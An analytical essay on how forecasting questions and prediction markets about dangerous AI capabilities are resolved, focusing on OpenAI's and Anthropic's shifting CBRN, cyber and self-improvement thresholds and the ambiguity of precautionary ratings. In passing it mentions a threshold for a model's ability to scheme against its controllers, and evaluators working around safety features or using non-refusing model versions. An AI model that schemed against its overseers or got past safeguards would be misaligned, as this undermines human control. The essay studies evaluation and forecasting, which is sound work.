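Institutions usually outlast a market's creator, and some can test models before release. Their names can change, as when the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but a sensible judge would accept the successor. Cautious language is a more serious problem, because a report that AI "could" lower barriers would not settle a question that requires an explicit statement that it has. An institution may not have a single view. RAND published both the 2024 study and, in December 2025, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a later version of Brent and McKelvey's argument.

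The regulatory route is the weakest because governments often regulate risks that nobody has confirmed. A sentence in a law's preamble could therefore settle the market even if no model has the capability.

Having five routes also makes it more likely that a mistake will decide the outcome. Suppose the ability never appears, but each route independently has a 10% chance of being met by mistake. The chance that at least one is met is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same people write, read and cite many of these documents, so their mistakes would tend to coincide.

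*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) describes an alternative from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. This method combines several overlapping questions into an index, so one faulty indicator shifts the result a little instead of deciding it. The index takes more work to write, and forecasters can find answering similar questions dull.

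The market's title refers to people with a high-school education, but the approved bodies need only mention non-experts to settle it. A chemist with a doctorate might be a non-expert in virology. Such a mismatch can easily occur. Members of the student group in OpenAI's 2024 study had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than the company had expected.

### A council for questions with no source

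Some questions have no suitable institution to settle them. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023), a long list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposes giving such questions to a resolution council, a group that would reach a judgement when no plain fact could settle the matter. One question on the list, which no event will ever answer if all goes well, is whether it will be possible by 2030, 2035 or 2048 to create a pathogen that would kill more than 70% of the world's population if released.

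A council can rule on what would happen if somebody tried. For example, a forecaster in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any human. By 2020 the methods probably existed, but perhaps nobody had built that particular program. If so, a judge who read the question literally would have to answer NO, while a council could decide that a competent team would succeed.

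Anyone who thinks the council's Othello ruling is wrong can safely check it by building the program. No one is allowed to check a ruling on bioweapons this way, so the council's mistakes could go unnoticed for years, and its members would get little feedback on their judgement.

Mathers and colleagues wrote that using a council for a question about the risk of an AI takeover would partly defeat the point, because its members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. The same applies to a council on biological weapons that sees only published evidence. Forecasters would be predicting how a few people will interpret documents that the forecasters can also read. A council adds information only if its members have private evidence or much better judgement than the forecasters.

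Under the plan for an earlier council of AI researchers, at least five members from different organisations and technical fields would decide by majority vote and would not have to give reasons. A majority vote settles nearly every question, but if the council gives no reasons, forecasters learn little about how it will rule next time.

Metaculus does not let question authors or other users settle questions, although its approval checklist allows an external third party to do so. A proposal on the Metaculus discussion page *Self resolving question methods* was for a panel of three to rule if the community's forecast had not already converged on a near-certain answer. If the three disagreed, the question would resolve as ambiguous.

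The cost of requiring unanimity is easy to calculate. If each panelist independently has an 80% chance of being right:

P(all right) = 0.8³ = 0.512

P(all wrong) = 0.2³ = 0.008

P(disagreement) = 1 − 0.512 − 0.008 = 0.48

The panel would almost never give a wrong answer, but it would leave 48% of questions unsettled. A majority vote by the same people would settle every question and be wrong about 10% of the time. Real panelists see the same evidence and share some assumptions, so they would disagree less often and make the same mistakes more often. The distortion from annulment also returns if contested evidence tends to be more common when an ability is real than when it isn't.

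### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute puts some questions to a much larger group, the 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations in its monthly LEAP survey (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In one question, members predict whether the panel will describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. In another, they estimate when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) exists.

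A panel can answer such questions without a perfect definition, because its members can vote without agreeing on one. Sempere recalls that Misha Yagudin, a fellow forecaster, knew of at least five ways to define human-level AI for forecasting purposes. With a panel, the answer depends on its members' judgment, and all the ambiguity lies in how they interpret the question. Sempere warns that predicting another group's view adds a layer of indirection.

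LEAP's first results show how easily people overlook that layer. The experts' average figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match it. But members had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario. If they had all been certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid, 28% slow and 49% moderate, the average would have been the same, but the chance of rapid coming first would have been zero. The institute changed the wording after readers pointed this out.

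The choice of members can also change the verdict. Differences between forecasters accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, so a different panel might reach a different majority verdict. LEAP draws on computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. A panel on biological weapons would need virologists and former weapons inspectors, who are far fewer in number.

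Panelists who forecast their own vote also have a small conflict of interest, because they can vote to make their earlier forecasts come true. The conflict hardly matters on a panel of 339 people but would on a panel of three. Even a large, honest panel can be wrong, as most forecasters were about how much language models would help in the laboratory trial. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided needing a final verdict on some questions by scoring forecasters against one another.

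### Access, independence and secrecy

Verifiers with good access to a model are often not independent of its developer. Walsh points out that a company studying its own model will always be suspected of a conflict of interest, while outside researchers may not get access to unreleased or modified models, such as the GPT-4 version that answered dangerous questions. RAND's teams had to work around the safety features, so their results partly measured how well they could do that.

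The small number of specialists makes independence harder still. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Rocco Casagrande helped to found, designed and graded the tasks in OpenAI's study. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had also briefed the White House on the danger. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, he brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a possible pandemic agent to the briefing in spring 2023, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The test tubes showed officials that a chatbot could tell an expert what to collect, but not that a novice could collect the same ingredients or put them together. Forecasters had no chance to examine this evidence at the time.

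A government agency can have independence and access, but it may not be free to publish what it finds. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge under classified conditions. Anthropic does not publish the results, and has said that the agency gives it only high-level findings and guidance. The agency has good reason to withhold the details, because telling outsiders which answers were correct would confirm secret information. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists government bodies and national laboratories among the company's partners, so some of the best evidence on biology may stay private too.

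An agency might still announce that a model had passed, because good news is less sensitive. Suppose it publishes a reassuring result 80% of the time and an alarming one only 10% of the time, and the question is void if it publishes nothing. With the same 60% belief as before, the question has a 0.06 chance of resolving YES and a 0.32 chance of resolving NO, so the price is 0.06/0.38, or 16%. A newspaper reader would conclude from that price that the danger was remote, even though every trader thought it was 60% likely.

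The agency could avoid this by agreeing in advance to publish one of two fixed sentences on a set date, whatever the result. Neither sentence would reveal technical detail, and if the agency kept to the agreement, the price would match what traders believed about the test result. But hostile governments would learn from an alarming sentence which model was worth stealing, so the agency would be most tempted to break the agreement when the result was alarming, which is also when the public would most need to know it.

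## OpenAI's weapons-risk rating for 2025: a rating scale that changed mid-question

In late 2024 the organisers of a survey on AI progress based four questions on OpenAI's published danger ratings. Such ratings seem easier to forecast than a panel's verdict because anyone can look them up, but OpenAI changed the scale less than three months after the survey closed.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a forecasting survey that 421 people took between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers came from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, an AI system with a "pre-mitigation score" of High or above on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

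The median respondent saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would give a model this rating within a year, according to results that Epoch AI published after the deadline. Yet half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### The 2023 scale

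Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy (acting independently and improving AI systems). For CBRN, the levels meant roughly the following.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines |
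| Medium | Help existing experts create a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or let anyone with basic training create a threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, let anyone at all create a known one, or do the whole job unaided when connected to equipment |

OpenAI gave each model a pre-mitigation score, without its safeguards, and a post-mitigation score, with them, in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers could use versions specially trained for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation scores were Medium or lower, so it had to add protections before releasing a model with a pre-mitigation score of High. The organisers chose the pre-mitigation score, which is closer to the model's underlying ability.

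OpenAI had warned that the scale might change, calling the framework a living document and its definitions of the levels "speculative". But the survey question included no rule for how to settle it if the scale changed.

The starting point was the scorecard for OpenAI's September 2024 model, o1-preview, but the organisers' write-up and Epoch AI's differ on its ratings. Binksmith and colleagues list o1-preview as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. The scorecard reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* confirms that Epoch AI is right. OpenAI's later system card for the full o1 model also gives the chemical and biological score as "Medium (same as o1-preview)".

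The mistake did not affect the ruling, because YES required a rating of High regardless of the starting level. But it makes a YES look more surprising than it should, since OpenAI had to raise its rating by only one level in a year, from Medium to High, rather than by two from Low.

### The revision of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has three main categories, Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement. The company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion altogether because it decided that persuasion did not meet the new framework's criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or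 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its decisions. It replaced the scorecard with "Capabilities Reports", according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. So by the end of April, the CBRN category, the scorecard and the pre-mitigation score no longer existed.

The meaning of High changed as well. A model now reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The 2023 definition set no baseline year, so a tester could have compared a new model with whatever tools people already had. Under that definition, a model could also reach High by helping an expert develop a new kind of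 threat, a route OpenAI has since removed.

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that, because of the revision, the CBRN and persuasion questions "will resolve AMBIGUOUS". They had already settled the cybersecurity and autonomy questions as YES, because two OpenAI systems had reached Medium in those categories before the scale changed.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, placed both models below High in all three categories, so there was not yet a High rating to dispute. But OpenAI had already hinted at one in its earlier system card for Deep Research, writing that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

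### A High rating without proof

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain". The company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its "defined threshold for High capability", but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

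This classification was precautionary, meaning that OpenAI treated the model as having crossed the threshold without having established that it had. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements since then, though each had looked minor, could together put a model over it.

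The test results were mixed:

- On questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert.
- On unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it beat the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates but did not reach the experts' consensus score.
- SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.
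- Specialists from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, found that it gave no significant help with designing new threats beyond what existing resources offered.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. Since the threshold is about novices, this evidence does not show that the model had crossed it, but it does make it hard to be confident that the model had not.

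Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice, but thought releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution new technologies need.

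The reasoning behind such a decision is a comparison of costs. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without protections would be nine times as costly as protecting a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, protecting it is worthwhile when:

9p > 1 − p, so when p > 0.10

If the unprotected release would be 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's framework contains no such cut-off and relies on the "holistic judgment" of a group of company leaders. Outsiders can therefore infer from a precautionary rating that the company's estimate was above some cut-off, but not where the cut-off was.

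In 2024, a lack of proof had led OpenAI to rate o1-preview Medium. The company was still developing a hands-on laboratory test of whether its models could help novices. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the Medium rating let OpenAI release the model without special protections. In July 2025, a similar lack of proof led to a High rating. The survey's respondents had seen only the earlier practice when they made their forecasts, so to predict the rating they had to foresee a change in OpenAI's standard of proof as well as progress in its models.

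OpenAI continued the new practice in the *GPT-5* system card, giving the main reasoning model the same precautionary rating in almost the same words.

### The case for YES, NO and annulment

Epoch AI's results table lists the CBRN question as "Yes" and the persuasion question as "N/A". The organisers had announced in May that they would annul both questions, but they annulled only the persuasion question and counted the CBRN one. In its post, Epoch AI explains that the persuasion question was annulled because the category was removed. It doesn't explain why the CBRN question was counted, and directs readers to the survey page for the reasoning behind each result.

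Epoch AI's comments offer a possible justification. In its post, Epoch AI quotes the 2023 definition of High and remarks that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, "seems to have met this bar". But the question was about what OpenAI would report, not the ability itself.

The better argument for YES starts with OpenAI's own rating of ChatGPT agent as High. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called it the first model the company had "classified as 'High' capability for biorisk". Biological weapons are part of CBRN, and the old and new definitions of High both cover help for people with basic training. The missing pre-mitigation score is not a serious obstacle, because under the new framework OpenAI still tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. Someone who took the survey in December 2024 and then read the July announcement would probably have thought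 the event had happened.

A strict reader can still argue for NO. OpenAI never reported a pre-mitigation CBRN score of High. The *o3-mini System Card* gives one of the last ratings on the old scale, a Medium. After the revision, OpenAI decided to "treat" a model as High while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The framework lists three steps the company's advisers can take after reviewing test results: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include treating a model as High without proof. On this reading, the deadline passed without the required report, much as TradeSports ruled in the case of the North Korean missile launch.

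Annulment has precedent and consistency on its side. The resolution source had stopped publishing the rating, which is a standard reason to void a question, and the organisers had publicly promised to do so. The same revision also voided the persuasion question. The two cases are not quite alike, though, because CBRN had a close successor in the new framework and persuasion had none. (Both old names have since returned in some form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws such as California's, lists CBRN and "harmful manipulation" among its risk categories.)

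YES seems the best of the three rulings. The respondents were forecasting a public decision by OpenAI, and OpenAI made that decision in the part of CBRN that worried people most. The main doubt is whether "having" a High score means OpenAI had established the ability or had only assigned the rating. The original wording, "reported by OpenAI as having", fits the second reading slightly better.

A High rating on the new scale was good evidence for YES, because a model that reaches the new High would usually have reached the old one too, although the 2021 baseline leaves some room for doubt. The lack of a High rating would have been weaker evidence for NO, because a model that falls short of the new High might still have met the old definition by helping an expert develop a new threat, or through nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI was no longer rating models on those points.

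Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated how much language models could help non-experts in biology. It also suggested that some had overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report higher risks, and thought respondents had made the same mistake about a cybersecurity test. The YES ruling cannot show that respondents were wrong about biology, because someone who correctly expected OpenAI to find no proof of help to novices, but did not expect a precautionary rating, would have made the same low forecast and scored just as badly.

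### What the ruling does to a forecast

The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better, for the median forecast of 30% and two others.

| Forecast | After YES | After NO | After annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | None |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | None |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | None |

Because there were so few questions, the disputed CBRN ruling alone determines whether the typical respondent did better or worse than guessing. The median forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy were 60% and 65%. Both questions resolved YES, for scores of 0.16 and about 0.12 (lower is better). If the CBRN question is void, the average is 0.14, which is a good result. If it counts as YES, the average over three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. If it had counted as NO, the average would have been 0.12. These figures are only an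 illustration, since the survey's leaderboard used a different scale, with scores from about −6 to 2.

The change of plan also made the scoring lopsided. A High rating on the new scale counted as YES, but if OpenAI had given no model that rating in 2025, the organisers would presumably have kept their promise and annulled the question instead of resolving it as NO.

Suppose that a forecaster in December 2024 saw a 30% chance of a High rating, whatever scale OpenAI was using, and separately a 50% chance that OpenAI would revise the scale. If the forecaster had known how the organisers would respond to a revision, the probabilities would have been:

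P(YES) = 0.30

P(NO) = 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

P(void) = 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

Since void questions are not scored, the best forecast would have been 0.30 / 0.65 = 46% instead of 30%. Once OpenAI revised the scale, the question could no longer resolve NO under this approach, so the best forecast was 100% however unlikely a High rating seemed. The survey had closed by then, so nobody could take advantage of this.

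People could still update their forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus, where AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* directed visitors to copies of the questions. On 8 July 2025, nine days before the ChatGPT agent rating, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) had nine forecasters and a community prediction of 40%. The question was scheduled to close on 31 December 2025 and resolve the following day.

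A copy of the Metaculus page from 16 July 2026 shows a community prediction of 10% and no resolution. The prediction had fallen by 30 points over a period in which OpenAI announced the rating that the survey's organisers counted as YES. Some forecasters may have taken the wording literally and decided that OpenAI could no longer issue a CBRN score. With so few participants, one or two people may also have moved the figure. A forecast of 10% would get a Brier score of 0.81 if Metaculus resolves the question YES, as the organisers did, and 0.01 if it resolves NO. If Metaculus annuls the question, the forecast won't affect anyone's record there, although it counted against people in the survey.

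## Questions on the date a developer reports a dangerous threshold crossed

The survey question about OpenAI's rating had a one-year deadline. Between 25 June and 2 July 2025, Metaculus opened a series of much longer-running questions on when a developer will first report that a model has reached a named level of danger. Several stay open until 2041, so their wording has to still work after many revisions of the policies they refer to. The first difficult case came within three weeks, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary rating in biology.

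### Eight questions and very few forecasters

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) covers the High and Critical levels in cybersecurity. Other questions with the same opening words cover AI self-improvement, and biology and chemistry. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covers level 4 on CBRN weapons, and another Anthropic question covers AI research. *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covers CBRN. Two more Google questions are called *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025). One covers machine-learning research, and the other covers "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to scheme against the people controlling it.

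| Developer and subject | Estimated date of first report | Forecasters | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: 20 April 2026; Critical: 23 April 2027 | 1 | October and November 2025 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: 14 April 2026; Critical: 16 August 2027 | 1 | October and November 2025 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | High: 7 April 2029; Critical: October 2032 | 42 | October 2025 |
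| OpenAI, self-improvement | High: 16 December 2028; Critical: September 2031 | 45 | November 2025 |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Level 4: 16 October 2027 | 3 | August and November 2025 |
| Google, CBRN | Uplift level 1: after June 2036 | 1 | November 2025 |
| Google, machine-learning research | Autonomy level 1: 11 February 2029; uplift level 1: 24 February 2029 | 6 | October 2025 |
| Google, instrumental reasoning | Level 1: 1 June 2026; level 2: 13 August 2027 | 1 | August 2025 |

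Four of the eight questions show one person's guess, and three of those guesses are given as an exact date. The eight questions together had drawn one comment. Only self-improvement attracted many forecasters, and even there the estimated date for Critical moved 13 months earlier between two copies of the page, while the number of forecasters rose by three.

The forecast dates for Google's two AI research thresholds are also inconsistent. Google defines autonomy level 1 as fully automating AI research at a competitive cost, and uplift level 1 as AI substantially speeding up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Full automation would almost certainly double the pace, so uplift level 1 should come no later than autonomy level 1, but the six forecasters put it 13 days later.

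Manifold users copied some of the questions and got different answers. In *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, four traders put the median date in the second half of 2027, more than a year before the Metaculus date. In *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, five traders put the chance of reaching the level at 50% before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, because anything that happens before the earlier date has also happened before the later one.

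The Manifold copies reproduce the Metaculus background text and settle each question "as reported by" the developer. They quote the definition of each level from the policy in force in mid-2025. Neither the Metaculus titles nor this background specifies how to treat a precautionary rating. Developers also hedge when they deny that a model has reached a level. On the uplift level, Google answered "Likely no" for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had no dedicated test and was relying on the model's weak results on a general research benchmark.

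### OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026

OpenAI made three announcements in 2026 that could settle the cybersecurity question. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch the company was "treating as High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

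The decision rested on three tests of hacking skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which OpenAI considered "necessary but not sufficient" for High. In its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, OpenAI had plainly said that the previous model did not reach High, because its results were not consistent enough. The two models tied on one test. On the test OpenAI uses for consistency, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%, a difference of about three successes across 34 challenges tried three times each. A small improvement in a score can therefore change a company's wording a great deal.

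Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful in a post that called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). Anyone settling a question "as reported by OpenAI" would have to choose between Altman's post and the company's technical report, published the same day.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level. That level requires a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI had used the same phrase in February alongside a rating. In August it used the phrase alongside tighter security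 and more testing instead, and it did not name Astra Critical until 1 September, when it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model "meets" the threshold.

In the August post, OpenAI also changed how it described its earlier models. It wrote that they had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold" and did not mention precaution. In September it again said it had "treated" the February model "as" High. A judge could read the August sentence as OpenAI's first plain report of a High model, or as loose phrasing.

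The next table shows which date each form of question would select, if a judge reads the August sentence as a report.

| The question asks when OpenAI first states that | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| it cannot rule out the level | 5 February 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| it is treating a model as being at the level | 5 February 2026 | 7 August or 1 September 2026 |
| a model has reached the level, counting posts by its leaders | 5 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
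| a model has reached the level, counting only company documents | 7 August 2026 at the latest | 1 September 2026 |

The lone forecaster gave 20 April 2026 as the date for High. That was 74 days too late if the February announcement counts, and 109 days too early if the August sentence is required. The forecaster may have had no view about the wording, but someone who saw the ambiguity could have arrived at a similar date. If they expected a precautionary rating in February and an outright one in August, and gave each reading of the question an even chance, their median would fall somewhere in between, perhaps in April, even though they expected nothing to happen then.

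The wording matters much less for Critical. The estimate of 23 April 2027 was nearly eight months too late measured against the September announcement, and more than eight measured against the August one. The forecaster expected about a year between the two levels, but OpenAI took seven months counting from February, or 25 days counting from the August sentence. People who use such dates to measure how fast AI is advancing would get very different speeds from the same events.

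### Why biology stayed "treated as" High

OpenAI could go from "cannot rule out" to "meets" within a month because software can be attacked in a laboratory without harming anybody. Its specialists tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. This was direct evidence of the ability, but OpenAI still had to use some judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the post describes only a few targets.

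Developers have no such shortcut in biology. In February 2026, seven months after the ChatGPT agent rating, OpenAI was still "treating" its newest model as High in biology rather than stating outright that it was. A question that can be settled only by an outright statement could stay open for years after a model gains the ability, because the company cannot lawfully get the proof it would need.

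The Metaculus biology question was in this position from its third week. Copies of its page from October and November 2025 still estimated 14 April 2026 as the date for High, although OpenAI had announced the ChatGPT agent rating in July. The question more likely stayed unresolved through neglect than because Metaculus had decided that a precaution doesn't count, since it had one forecaster and no comments, and the estimate did not change between the two copies. Perhaps the forecaster never came back, and nobody asked an administrator to look.

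### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards on Manifold

Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, used ASL-3 to describe AI systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. By 2025 the company was using the label for two sets of safeguards. One makes a model's files harder to steal, and the other limits its misuse for CBRN weapons.

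Anthropic activated both for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training. In Anthropic's own trial, novices with the model did about 2.5 times as well as those without it, below the fivefold difference the company had set as the sign of significant risk.

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required the company or its leaders to assert this "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" before the end of 2025. After the May announcement the creator planned to resolve the market YES the next morning. A trader objected, quoting Anthropic's statement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. The creator accepted that this was hedging and decided to wait for a final determination.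 Under the rules, though, the market would resolve NO on 1 January 2026 if no clear announcement came, so waiting favoured NO. Traders seem not to have expected that, since a copy from August 2025 shows a price of 89%. (Under the same rule Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex might have been enough for YES, because it came from a company's leader and contained no hedge.)

The creator of another market took the opposite approach to the same announcement. The rules of Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* delayed resolution until six months after the first qualifying disclosure. The creator provisionally counted the Claude Opus 4 notice, and would drop it only if Anthropic later judged the model to be ASL-2. Anthropic did not, and the market resolved to "Other" on 24 November, because the list of answers ended in early 2025 and nobody had added the right quarter.

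Both creators were trying to be fair. One would not count hedged evidence until Anthropic confirmed it, while the other would count it until Anthropic withdrew it. Since Anthropic had little reason to do either, the default was likely to decide the outcome.

These markets also differ on which date counts. Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system* uses the date of the first public report with credible evidence, which may be later than the end of the model's training and earlier than any consensus. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* uses the end of training. Anthropic need not publish that date, so the creator planned to poll users for a "best guess". The rules sensibly void the market a year after Anthropic announces a policy that would prevent disclosure, but they do not cover the case where Anthropic stays silent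 without announcing such a policy.

### CBRN-4 becomes CB-2

Forecasters had even less to work with for ASL-4, which Anthropic's original policy left undefined because it was "too far from present systems". Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* quotes that policy, and traders gave the announcement a 7% chance by the end of 2025.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision defined CBRN-4 as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme that already has expert teams. The help could consist of designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing work or dramatically lowering technical barriers. The Metaculus question for which three forecasters gave 16 October 2027 uses this level.

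In 2026 Anthropic adopted new labels: CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, roughly corresponds to CBRN-3, and CB-2, for novel ones, roughly corresponds to CBRN-4. Nuclear and radiological weapons are no longer in the name, and the emphasis on novelty makes CB-2 narrower than the level it replaced. A model that greatly sped up a state's work on a known pathogen could meet the definition of CBRN-4 but not CB-2.

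If Anthropic announces that a model has crossed CB-2, an administrator could reasonably resolve the older Metaculus question about CBRN-4 YES. An announcement that a model remains below CB-2 would be much weaker grounds for resolving it NO, because the model might still have met CBRN-4 by speeding up existing work. Anthropic has no reason to keep testing for CBRN-4 now that it has dropped that level, so the question may never get a direct answer.

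FutureSearch's later question, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, covers three thresholds: CB-2, "Cyber Tier 2" and automated AI research. It also resolves YES if Anthropic activates equivalent safeguards, so a precaution like the one for Claude Opus 4 would be enough. FutureSearch put the chance of YES by 21 May 2027 at 78%. It warned that Anthropic might describe new safeguards as a policy update or change its terms again, which could prevent a YES even if a model had the capability.

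### A threshold crossed by no particular model

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a crossing in a filing for investors, a form of report that none of these authors had foreseen. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* covers an amended filing in which the company warned that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold is about AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, judging that this model had not met the threshold,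 though it called the assessment uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's expectations for its research. But a question about the first "AI system" to reach a level does not allow for such a finding. The two forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) gave 14 August 2027 for research level 4 and 22 February 2028 for level 5. Anthropic had defined level 4 as fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and level 5 as dramatically accelerating the rate at which it scales up its models.

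The November finding is closest to level 5. It came 15 months before the forecasters' date, but it doesn't count on a literal reading, and FutureSearch excluded it from its own question for the same reason. The exclusion is defensible because the filing is partly a forecast, so a market that accepted it would be using one prediction to settle another.

### Reasons to report early, late or never

A developer has several reasons to report early. A mistaken warning does less harm than a missed danger, and a company that has warned the public is easier to defend if something goes wrong. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, which probably helped its standing there. A high rating can also attract customers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of cyber defence as a critical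 revenue stream, and a developer that announces its model can break into hardened systems, then offers it to selected defenders, is also advertising it.

Developers also have reasons to avoid reporting that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI's August notice meant slower development and a later release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. She also describes OpenAI rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines the levels used in the Metaculus questions. A company that can redefine the levels has less need to hide a result, because it can change how the result is classified. OpenAI did go on to classify Astra as Critical despite the delay and overhead, which is some evidence that it wasn't avoiding the label.

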